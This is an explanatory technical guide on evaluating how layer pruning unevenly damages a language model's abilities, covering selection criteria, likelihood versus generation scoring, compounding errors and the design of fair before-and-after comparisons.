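# How to Evaluate Uneven Capability Loss After Removing Layers from a Language Model

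## What it means to remove layers from a language model

Layer pruning makes a trained language model smaller and faster by permanently deleting some of its layers. A modern model is a stack of several dozen layers with the same design, and many models still answer questions well after losing a quarter of them. The shorter model takes less memory, does less computing for each word it produces, and runs on standard software. Width pruning, the main alternative, keeps every layer but makes each one narrower.

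Layer pruning damages a model's abilities unevenly, and the same deletion can leave some almost intact while ruining others. In *From LLMs to LRMs*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of a model with 8 billion parameters and retrained what was left. Its average score on seven multiple-choice and yes/no tests fell from 74.18% to 66.35%, while its score on PopQA, which tests recall of short facts, fell from 29.44% to 13.16%.

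### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, the software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector, the token's hidden state, passes through the layers one after another. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward module, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The models that Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) pruned in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness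 of the Deeper Layers* have between 32 and 80 layers and vocabularies of 32,000 to about 152,000 tokens.

### The residual equation

A layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. In symbols:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

Here x(l) is the hidden state that enters layer l, and f stands for everything that the layer's two modules compute with that layer's own weights. Applying the equation L times, for a model of L layers, gives the final hidden state as a sum:

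x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1))

Gromov and colleagues start from this sum. Its terms are not independent, because each layer's input already contains the contributions of all the layers before it. If the terms were numerous and independent, dropping a few would hardly change the total.

One deletion shows what follows. Write f for layer l and g for the layer after it. In the original model, the state after both layers is

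x(l) + f(x(l)) + g(x(l) + f(x(l)))

and once layer l is gone, it is

x(l) + g(x(l))

Removing layer f eliminates its contribution and makes the contribution of the next layer, g, less accurate, because g now receives x(l) instead of x(l) + f(x(l)). If f(x(l)) is small relative to x(l), the first loss is small, and g's input barely changes, so its output should also stay close to what it was. Removing a layer that changes its input little should therefore do little harm. The same reasoning applies to a run of consecutive layers if the state entering the run resembles the state leaving it.

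There is a mathematical reason to expect late layers to change the hidden state's direction only slightly. In most current models, each module rescales its input to a standard size before computing anything. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a freshly initialised model of this type, the hidden state grows in length roughly with the square root of the number of layers passed, while each layer's addition stays about the same size. Late additions are therefore small relative to the hidden state. The proof covers random weights only, but the paper also reports the same pattern in trained models. Layer-skipping experiments in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) indicate that, for the token being predicted, computations in the second half of the layers also depend very little on one another.

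Even if the deleted layers changed the hidden state only slightly, the first layer after the cut receives a state unlike those it handled in training, and its altered output goes on to every later layer. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) deleted 7 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and average accuracy on nine question-answering tests dropped from 67.77% to 42.60%. They then inserted a single matrix at the cut, fitted by least squares to map the hidden state before the deleted layers to the state that used to follow them. Without any training, this raised accuracy to 60.01%, recovering about 70% of the loss, so on these tests one linear map can imitate most of what the seven layers supplied.

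### Choosing the layers, deleting them, repairing the model

Pruning usually has three stages. The engineer first scores the layers by a selection criterion, usually by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the intact model. The engineer then deletes the chosen layers and connects the remaining ones, which in code means removing entries from a list. Because all layers have the same number of parameters, the target size determines how many to delete. The optional third stage is recovery training, which Gromov and colleagues call "healing". It adapts the shortened model to its new connections, and ranges from tuning a small set of added weights to continued training of the whole model on a large body of text.

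Most of the research effort has gone into the selection criterion, and four rules recur throughout the literature. (Whether they pick the right layers is a matter for the section on fair comparisons.)

**Block Influence** is the criterion of ShortGPT. Men and colleagues run unlabelled text through the model and record the hidden state of every token before and after each layer. For each token they compute the cosine similarity of the two states, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. They average over all tokens and subtract the average from 1:

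Block Influence = 1 − average cosine similarity of input and output

They then sort the layers by this score and delete the lowest. Suppose that a hidden state has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine is 0.995 and the Block Influence is 0.005, which makes the layer a candidate for deletion. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles would give a Block Influence of 0.29. Block Influence does not measure changes in length, so a layer that doubled the hidden state without changing its direction would score zero, even though deleting it would halve the length of the vector that reaches the next layer. Deleting layers creates this gap in magnitude whichever criterion is used to choose them. *Prune&Comp* (2025) addresses the gap by rescaling the hidden state with a factor estimated from calibration text.

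**Angular distance** is the measure that Gromov and colleagues use, and it scores a whole run of layers at once. For a run of n layers starting at layer l, they compare the state entering the run with the state leaving it:

d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine similarity of x(l) and x(l+n))

The distance is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. In the small example above it is about 0.03. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* measures the distance at the last token of each text, because only that token's state depends on the entire text, and combines the measurements over many texts. It tries every possible starting layer and deletes the run of layers with the smallest distance. Block Influence can pick layers scattered through the stack, but this rule always removes one contiguous block because, according to the paper, each separate gap creates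 its own mismatch.

**The change in perplexity** tests each layer by its effect on the model's predictions. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) remove each layer in turn, measure perplexity on ten samples of book text, and restore the layer before testing the next. They then delete, in a single step, the layers whose removal left perplexity lowest. A 32-layer model needs 32 measurements, whereas Block Influence needs one pass over the text. Because each layer is tested alone, the ranking may not predict the effect of removing several together. Some methods therefore recompute the scores after every deletion,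 which takes more computation. The combined effect can be large. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), deleting at least seven layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B in one step by this criterion raised average perplexity on three test sets from 10.27 to 21.02.

**Deepest layers first** is a rule that needs no calibration text. Gromov and colleagues delete layers from the second-to-last downwards and always keep the last, so pruning eight layers from a 32-layer model removes the 24th to the 31st. They treat recovery training as a required part of the rule because the pruned models did badly without it. The last layer is kept because deleting it can do a lot of damage. Men and colleagues found that deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention module gave 7.65, and deleting only its feed-forward module gave 12.35. They suspect that this feed-forward module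 is really part of the output step that turns the hidden state into a choice of token.

### Two ways to grade an answer

An evaluator can grade a model in two ways on a multiple-choice question such as "Which metal is liquid at room temperature: (A) lead, (B) mercury, (C) zinc or (D) tin?" A pruned model can pass one and fail the other.

In likelihood scoring, the model doesn't generate any text. The evaluator gives it the question and the options, ending with "Answer:", and takes whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the next token to be the model's answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a pruned model gives B a probability of 0.09, A 0.06, C 0.03 and D 0.02. The model scores a point, although 80% of the probability is on tokens that are not answers. The usual procedure, as *PalmX 2025* (2025) describes it, also rescales the four probabilities to add up to 1,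 which would turn B's 0.09 into 0.45. Scoring the letters avoids a bias against longer options that arises when evaluators score the full text of each option, because every extra token adds a negative log-probability to the total.

Under generation scoring, the model writes its answer token by token and the evaluator grades the text. If a line break is the most probable first token in the same pruned model, at 0.30, the text that follows it may never name a metal. The evaluator can also drop the options and ask only which metal is liquid at room temperature, so that the model must produce "mercury" from its whole vocabulary.

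Likelihood scoring remains common because written answers are hard to grade. "Mercury", "quicksilver" and "Hg" are all correct, but software that compares strings accepts only the forms someone has listed. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the field's "Key Problem" because the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Turning an open question into a multiple-choice one avoids this difficulty and often takes less compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that multiple choice takes one run of the model per option, while a written answer takes one run per token.

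A drawback of multiple-choice questions is that they test the ability to rank or check given answers more than the ability to come up with one, according to a long line of criticism summarised in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). For pruned models, the difference is large enough to change conclusions. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers and graded the same exam questions by likelihood and by the answers the models generated. They concluded that likelihood scoring substantially understates how fragile the models become.

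### Three kinds of task

Tests also differ in what they require of the model, and a useful evaluation covers three families.

**Factual knowledge** tasks, such as the mercury question, require the model to produce or recognise a fact stored in its weights. MMLU, a four-option exam across 57 subjects, mostly tests whether the model can recognise facts, while PopQA tests whether it can produce them.

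In **reasoning** tasks, the model must work through steps that each depend on the one before. For example, a laboratory has 51 grams of mercury, spills 6, and fills thermometers that take 3 grams each. How many can it fill? The answer, 15, is not in the question or the model's memory, and an error in the subtraction makes the division wrong too. The usual test is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Writing code is also a reasoning task.

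Tasks that test **use of information in the prompt** require the model to find and apply something the prompt contains. For example, the model might have to use a laboratory's inventory to name the shelf that holds the mercury. Summarising an article and looking up a value in a list of pairs also belong to this family. Song and colleagues separate this ability from memory by asking questions both with supporting evidence in the prompt (open-book) and without it (closed-book).

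Published labels are a poor guide to these families. Men and colleagues classify BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, as a knowledge test, but Gromov and colleagues describe it as reading comprehension, in which the model infers the answer from the accompanying text. Both papers classify HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, as reasoning, while Song and colleagues classify it as knowledge. An evaluator should ignore these labels and classify each test by what its questions require. Few tests measure only one capability. A math word problem, for example, also requires the model to read the numbers correctly from the prompt.

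The type of task and the grading method are separate choices, but published comparisons often change both at once. In Ding and colleagues' result, the model chooses among given answers on seven tests, which include reading comprehension and common sense, while on PopQA it has to write facts from memory. The results show that the loss was uneven, but not how much of the gap comes from recalling facts and how much from having to write the answers.

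## Why some abilities survive layer removal and others do not

Gromov and colleagues documented the uneven loss in seven open models: three sizes of Llama-2, two sizes of Qwen, Mistral-7B, and Phi-2. They removed increasing numbers of consecutive layers, each time choosing the block with the smallest angular distance. They tested the shortened models with and without recovery training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

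Accuracy on MMLU, the four-option exam, stayed near its original level until a certain share of the layers had been removed, and then fell to 25%, the chance level. That share was 45% to 55% for Llama-2, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for Qwen. Recovery training changed it only slightly. Accuracy on BoolQ, the yes/no test, also held steady at first and then dropped sharply.

Gromov and colleagues also measured next-token loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary web text. They divided it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that a value of 1 means guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. Without recovery training, the loss climbed steeply to 1 at about the same thresholds where MMLU accuracy collapsed. After recovery training, it rose slowly and linearly, with no jump at the point of the MMLU collapse. In Llama-2-70B, that collapse came somewhere between 40% and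 50% of layers removed.

Gromov and colleagues then ran three more tests on Llama-2-70B alone. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, began to fall as soon as the first layers were removed. Scores on MMLU with a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it picks an option, stayed flat. The researchers took these results as initial evidence that shallow layers store and retrieve knowledge while deeper ones serve higher-level computation such as mathematics. Three tests of one model are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since HellaSwag's classification as a reasoning test is disputed.

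Four explanations are in play, and more than one may be right. Each makes a prediction that an experiment can check.

- Abilities sit at different depths. Removing a layer should then hurt the abilities that use it and spare the rest, however the evaluator grades the answers.
- Errors compound over long outputs. A small rise in the error rate per token should do no visible harm to a one-token answer and great harm to a long one, whatever the subject.
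- Pruning damages elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or closing a bracket, which long tasks call on again and again. The damage should show even when the model performs the operation once, in a single token.
- Multiple-choice tests need only a coarse signal. Any ability should look sturdier when the model ranks given options than when it has to write the answer.

### Abilities at different depths

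The direct test is to remove one layer at a time, as in the perplexity criterion, but record a test score instead of perplexity. Plotting that score against the position of the removed layer gives a depth profile of the ability.

Song and colleagues measured how removing single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B changed its benchmark scores. On HellaSwag, removing one of the earliest layers lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points, while removing any one middle or late layer barely changed it and sometimes raised it slightly. On MathQA, a multiple-choice math benchmark, the worst loss was only about 6 points, but removing middle layers also lowered the score. Scores fell much further on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points in the worst cases, and layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most damaging to remove.

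Only the first two profiles can be compared cleanly, because they share a model and a grading method. The difference between them is modest. MathQA is graded by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, so comparing their results cannot show that mathematics itself needs the deeper layers. The size of a drop on a multiple-choice test also depends on how far above chance the intact model scored.

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) avoided this confusion by having the models write their answers on every test. They set the weights of one layer at a time to zero, which lets the hidden state pass through almost unchanged, and tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 harder mathematics problems and 1,000 trivia questions. Layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama were critical for mathematics,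 and removing one of them cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On the trivia questions, no layer stood out, and the most harmful single removal lowered accuracy by 10% to 30%.

Nepal and colleagues also repeated the experiment on four variants of each model: the base model, a version trained to follow instructions, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained on the outputs of a reasoning model. The same layers were critical in all four variants and at all five difficulty levels of the harder problem set. This consistency is the best evidence that an ability can depend on particular layers.

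This is poor evidence that reasoning depends on the deeper layers, however. Layer 23 is about four fifths of the way up Qwen's 28 layers, but layers 15 and 18 are near the middle of Llama's 32. Song and colleagues' summary also places reasoning in the deeper layers, but when they tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on GSM8K with a chain of thought, and then a version distilled from a reasoning model, the largest losses, 60 points or more, came from shallow and middle layers. They comment that the deeper layers mainly stabilise the result in that experiment. The losses from shallow layers are weak evidence about reasoning, because Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text.

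Song and colleagues also looked for "reasoning heads" inside the layers. An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing certain single heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while removing most of the others lowered it little or not at all. But layer 35 is the model's last layer and may work as part of the output step, so a head there might matter for writing any answer. Settling this would require removing the same heads and testing the model on written answers that involve no mathematics. In the distilled LLaMA, removing any single head in the three layers they examined lowered the score by no more than about 3 points.

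Layers 15 and 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are necessary for its mathematical ability, but keeping them is not enough to preserve it. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted the deepest quarter of the instruction-trained version, which left both layers in place, and fine-tuned the result on an instruction dataset. The model kept only 41% of its original GSM8K score. They use single-layer removal to find candidate failures and warn against adding up its effects to predict what a larger deletion will do.

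Two studies looked for evidence of a stronger version of the depth explanation, which holds that harder problems need more layers because each layer can build on the results of the one below, and found none. One of them, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), estimates the layer at which a model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction. One of its measures tracks whether a layer's output points against the hidden state it is added to, which suggests erasing, or along with it, which suggests strengthening what is already there. The effective depth is the layer where this measure turns from negative to positive.

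For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 28 layers, that switch came at layer 17 on HellaSwag, 20 on GSM8K and 18 on problems from the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. For the 32-billion-parameter version, with 64 layers, it came at layers 43, 46 and 43. Training a model to write long chains of thought did not move the switch deeper either. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model switched at layer 16 on all three tests. Hu and colleagues infer that such models improve by reasoning over longer text, without deeper computation for each token.

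*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which introduced the idea, reaches the same result with a different method. It computes a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question.

The measurements are rough, and the depth score rests on only 20 examples per level. Hu and colleagues' alternative measures take a provisional prediction from each layer and find where it comes close to the final one. These measures place the boundary in the 7-billion-parameter instruction model at layer 25 or 26, rather than between 17 and 20. For a small reasoning model, one of them gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tests, and Hu and colleagues concede that their metrics are somewhat unstable.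 Even so, no measure shows a consistent shift towards deeper layers on harder problems. This is evidence against the idea that harder problems need deeper layers, and it is compatible with Nepal and colleagues' finding that every mathematics problem, easy or hard, relies on the same few layers.

### Errors that compound

Suppose that every token in a written answer carries the same small probability p of a fatal error, meaning one that makes the final answer wrong whatever follows. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

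(1 − p)^n

For illustration, the table uses invented fatal error rates of 0.01% for an intact model and 0.1% after pruning.

| Length of answer | Correct at 0.01% per token | Correct at 0.1% per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 100 tokens | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 0.03% |

A test that scores a single token would miss a tenfold rise in the error rate per token, but the errors accumulate over longer answers. The pruned model scores slightly lower on 100-token solutions and loses more than half of its score on 1,000-token solutions. At 8,000 tokens, which a reasoning model may use on one problem, about 1 answer in 3,000 is still correct.

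The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every token, independent of one another and impossible to repair. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes this picture for language models in general, on the grounds that models often correct themselves midway and that a small fraction of "key tokens" determines whether a long answer holds together. It proposes two error rates instead of one:

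P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate, and e_non is the much lower error rate for all other tokens. An answer with 20 key tokens, a 5% error rate on each and no fatal errors elsewhere succeeds 36% of the time, whether it is 100 tokens long or 8,000. Under this model, the success rate depends on the number of steps that must be right, and length matters only when a longer answer contains more such steps. In the laboratory problem about 51 grams of mercury, the key tokens are the results 45 and 15, and the words around them could vary freely.

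*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction about when an error is final. If the grader requires an exact match with a reference text, any wrong token is final. In most language tasks, an error is final only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot get back to the right answer. To apply the formula to a test, an evaluator therefore needs to know which errors are final in that test.

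Gromov and colleagues cite the flat curve for MMLU with a chain of thought as evidence against compounding errors. The pruned Llama-2-70B wrote many tokens before answering, and its score did not drop any earlier than when it answered directly. But the intact model scored only about 43% with a chain of thought, against about 69% when it answered directly. Its score was therefore 18 points above chance instead of 44, which leaves less room for a loss to show. The lower score also suggests a second problem. If the written reasoning was not helping the model reach its answers, errors in that reasoning need not have lowered its score. The result would be stronger evidence on a test where the chain of thought raised the intact model's score.

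The formula can be applied in reverse to other data. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed eight attention modules from Mistral-7B-Instruct and, in a separate experiment, eight feed-forward modules. Each module is half of a layer, and the models received no recovery training. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, and NQ-Open consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words.

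| Test | Intact model | Eight attention modules removed | Eight feed-forward modules removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five likelihood-scored tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

Without the attention modules, the model kept 75% of its GSM8K score but only 3% of its MBPP score. If solutions to both were 150 tokens long, the extra fatal error rate would be about 0.2% per token for mathematics and 2.3% for code, more than ten times as high. The assumed length is a guess, and the MBPP score was low to begin with, but no plausible difference in length would explain a gap that wide. What the tokens have to accomplish matters at least as much as how many there are. The NQ-Open result supports this, because its answers are short and the model without feed-forward modules still lost nearly all of its score.

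A small constant error rate also cannot explain how some outputs failed. With four attention modules removed, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered an easy question about selling clips, but with eight removed, its answer turned into strings of random digits within about a dozen words.

Direct evidence that errors compound comes from a single prompt. He and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of the intact Qwen model and the version without eight attention modules at each step. The predictions were most similar at the first token, when both models had read identical text, and diverged sharply once each model was continuing its own output. Errors can only compound after a first error occurs, however, and how often pruning causes errors depends heavily on the task.

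### Damage to elementary operations

Faulty division is one source of such errors. In the wrong answers that Nepal and colleagues print, the models chose a sound method and explained it in fluent English but divided incorrectly. The question was how many hours a reader needs for 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. The intact Qwen model divided 120 by 0.4 pages per minute, got 300 minutes and answered 5 hours. Without layer 23, it set out the same method in numbered steps, but it calculated 120 divided by 0.4 as 2,400 and converted 2,400 minutes to 30 hours. Llama without layer 15 calculated 20 divided by 8 as 4 and converted 480 minutes to 96 hours.

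When Shrestha and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for the single digit that answers a small sum, deleting a quarter of its layers cut accuracy from 96% to 37%. They report similar damage to the closing of brackets in code (see the section on reasoning for both tests). Errors that compound over a long answer cannot explain a failure in the first token. The coarse-signal explanation doesn't fully explain it either, unless choosing among ten digits counts as a much finer choice than choosing among four letters.

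*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* suggests why a late layer can matter so much for arithmetic and so little for most other tasks. When layers in the second half of the model were skipped only for the earlier tokens of a text, the computations for later tokens hardly changed, although the same layers were important for predicting the next token. Late layers may therefore mainly settle which exact token comes next. Several words would often do in ordinary prose, but a calculation has only one right digit at each position, and every later step builds on a wrong one. This would make digits a good example of the key tokens in the two-rate formula, but that is a conjecture, since the experiments did not examine how models produce digits.

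Removing layers damages more than arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from a version that had lost seven layers and undergone recovery training. Logic errors, where the solution sets up the problem wrongly, made up 67 of the first sample and 66 of the second, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. The paper emphasises that rise, but the samples are the same size even though the intact model fails about 11% of the problems and the pruned one about 71%. As a share of all problems, logic errors grew from roughly 7% to 47%, and pure calculation errors from 1.5% to 16%. Calculation errors grew by a larger factor, but logic errors account for about two thirds of the new failures, so an evaluator who tests only arithmetic will miss most of the loss.

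### A coarse signal is enough for multiple choice

Likelihood scoring only requires the correct option to get a higher probability than the others. In the liquid metal example, the pruned model would still get the question right if its probabilities for B (0.09) and A (0.06) both fell a hundredfold. Next-token loss rises whenever the probability of the correct token falls, which is one reason it can increase while the exam score stays the same.

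The last step of the model's computation makes this more precise. The output step gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If pruning shifts the logit of token i by Δ_i, the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens i and j changes by the factor

exp(Δ_i − Δ_j)

Shifting every token's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. A would overtake B only if its logit rose by more than ln(0.09/0.06), or about 0.41, relative to B's. He and colleagues approximate the change in the whole distribution. At the usual sampling setting, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of their difference, is about half the variance of the shifts, with each token weighted by its original probability. Large, uneven shifts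 among the most likely tokens therefore contribute most to the divergence. These are the tokens the model samples from when it generates text.

They checked this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight attention modules removed. On multiple-choice prompts, the option letters mostly lay in the tail of the token distribution, where the shifts were milder, and the letter with the highest probability often stayed the same even when the top of the distribution had changed drastically. This explains the Mistral results in the table, where removing eight attention modules left the average on likelihood-scored tests steady but lowered the score on every written test. Song and colleagues saw the same split when they graded identical MMLU questions in different ways, which rules out harder subject matter as the reason for the decline on written tests.

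The coarse-signal explanation has the widest support of the four, but it leaves two of the original observations unexplained. One is the sudden drop in accuracy. The margin between right and wrong answers varies from question to question, so increasing damage should change the closest answers first and the rest later, and accuracy should fall gradually. In the results of Gromov and colleagues, accuracy instead stays flat and then falls sharply. They list as an open question why recovery training smooths out the jump in loss but not the one in accuracy.

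The other is HellaSwag, a four-option test whose score began to fall as soon as layers were removed. Its options are whole sentence endings, and the standard evaluation adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each one. The score therefore depends on next-token prediction over a stretch of text, which may be why it declines steadily, as the loss does. However, Song and colleagues found that removing any single middle or late layer from LLaMA-3.1-8B did not harm its HellaSwag score. The two experiments differ in model, size and number of layers removed, and nobody has run them side by side. Until someone does, evaluators can't assume that a score will hold up because the test is multiple-choice.

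## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

In a before-and-after comparison, an evaluator scores a model, removes some of its layers and scores it again. The difference measures the effect of the removal only if everything else stays the same, and in published work it often doesn't. Studies start from different models, choose layers by different rules, use different calibration text and add different amounts of recovery training. Any of these choices can move a score by ten points or more.

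Ding and colleagues controlled more of them than most. They compared an instruction-following model and a reasoning model that share the same 32-layer backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction-following model was Tulu 3, whose training data is public. No reasoning model came with all of its training data, so they made one by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on OpenThoughts, a public set of worked solutions. They applied nine pruning methods at ratios of 20%, 40% and 60%:

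- Four methods delete whole layers. They use Block Influence, the change in perplexity, a gradient-based estimate of each layer's effect on the loss, and SLEB, which deletes one layer, rescores the rest and repeats.
- Two methods, LLM-Pruner and SliceGPT, make the layers narrower.
- Three methods, MOD, D-LLM and SkipGPT, keep every layer but decide for each token which ones to run.

The 17 tests consisted of seven classification tests with given answers, five "generation" tests (instruction following, truthfulness, recall of facts and two sets of programming tasks) and five reasoning benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. Every pruned model received recovery training on the same data used to train its original model.

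The design has a serious limit because the two models had no test in common. The instruction-following model took the classification and generation tests, and the reasoning model took the reasoning benchmarks. Averaged across the four layer-removal methods, the loss at a 20% ratio was 10% of the original score on classification and 44% on reasoning. That gap could reflect differences between the models as well as between the tasks. Recovery training also differed, at 10,000 steps for the instruction-following model and at most 3,000 for the reasoning model. Attributing the gap to the tasks would require testing both models on both sets of tests after equal training. The gap between classification and generation, 10% against 23%, is easier to interpret because the same model took both.

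### The original model

The best starting point is the exact model that the pruned version would replace. A base model, trained only to predict text, works for likelihood scoring but often answers open questions badly, so its scores on written answers have little room to fall. An instruction-following model works for every kind of test. A reasoning model should be included if people will use it for long solutions, and it should also be run on the easier tests.

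The evaluator should score the intact model afresh, with the same software, prompts and grading as the pruned one, because published baselines are too inconsistent to use instead. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) and *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko et al., 2026) both report scores for the intact Llama-3-8B, and on the six tests they share, those scores differ by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The largest difference is close to the 1.9 points the model lost on average when Jo and colleagues deleted two layers with their method.

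### The selection criterion

Block Influence and angular distance are based on the idea that a layer can be removed if it barely changes the hidden state's direction. Hinostroza and colleagues proved that this can fail completely. They constructed a small model in which one layer adds a tiny signal marking the correct answer, and the next layer amplifies it enough to determine the output. Other layers make large changes to parts of the hidden state that the output step ignores. The layer that adds the signal gets the lowest score in the model, but removing it reduces accuracy from 100% to zero.

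Cosine similarity also misjudges the importance of layers in real models, though less severely. In OLMo, an open model with 32 layers, layer 16 looks unimportant by cosine similarity, but deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Over the middle layers of three models, the cosine score had a weak to moderate correlation with the actual loss of accuracy, with magnitudes of 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo.

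Jo and colleagues argue that perplexity has a different weakness: it measures fluency over the whole vocabulary, while a multiple-choice test depends on telling a few candidate answers apart. They read a provisional prediction from each layer and delete the layers that least often make the model more certain. When they removed 8 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers this way, without recovery training, the model averaged 60.9% on seven multiple-choice tests. The average was 56.6% with the perplexity criterion and 76.5% for the intact model. These tests don't measure how well either criterion protects written answers.

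The criterion for choosing layers also affects which abilities the model keeps. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers by several criteria, using each test's own training questions as calibration data. Choosing layers by perplexity gave 59.0% on MMLU and 53.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, while choosing by cosine similarity gave 44.1% and 67.8%. Evaluators who each tried only one of these criteria would have reached opposite conclusions about which test is more fragile.

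Two tests for redundant layers can disagree even when they are built on the same idea. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compares two ways to test whether a pair of layers does the same job. The replacement test overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of the other's, while the interchange test swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. Each test measures how much the model's next-token predictions change. Garcia then used each test to choose three layers to delete from Qwen3-8B. Deleting the layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity by 10%, while deleting those chosen by replacement raised it by 48%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 40% and 39%, and deleting three randomly chosen layers also raised perplexity by 40%. Whether a layer counts as redundant therefore depends on the model and the test, and these results cover only perplexity.

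The same pruning criterion can select different layers in different studies. Garcia used Block Influence to choose layers 2, 3 and 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and removing them raised perplexity by 490%. Ding and colleagues applied it to two models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, and it ranked layers 23 to 28 as least important in both. Because the rankings for these two models agree so closely, fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the difference from Garcia's result, and the implementations probably differ. A report should list the layers removed and state whether numbering starts at 0 or 1.

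Layers also interact, so the effects of removing them individually don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Garcia deleted layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2-Medium one at a time, which raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%. Those increases sum to 17.0%, but deleting all three together raised perplexity by 22.3%. Hinostroza and colleagues found a larger effect when they removed eight layers from Mistral-7B and measured accuracy on mathematics text. Accuracy was 0.22 after they removed the eight layers that looked least important in the intact model, but 0.44 when they removed one layer at a time and rescored the remaining layers after each removal.

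Judging layers individually causes larger errors as more layers are removed. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting the best pair of layers gave a perplexity of 15.43, only slightly better than the 15.45 from deleting the two that looked least important individually. With nine layers removed from Llama-3-8B, perplexity on Wikipedia text was about 2,550 when layers were chosen by Block Influence and 5,930 when they were chosen by the perplexity criterion. SLEB, which rescores the layers after each deletion, gave 64. The paper's own method, which estimates each layer's contribution across many combinations, gave 45.

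An evaluator judging one particular pruned model can accept whatever criterion was used to choose which layers to remove. Supporting a claim about layer removal in general requires testing at least two criteria that pick different layers, plus a control that removes the same number of layers at random, repeated with several random seeds.

### Calibration data

Calibration text can be general (web pages, Wikipedia), a sample of the model's training data, or benchmark questions. General text is easy to obtain and doesn't favour any particular test. Training data matches what the model learned, but few developers publish it. Benchmark questions show what the model needs for those tasks, but using them risks tuning the pruned model to the test.

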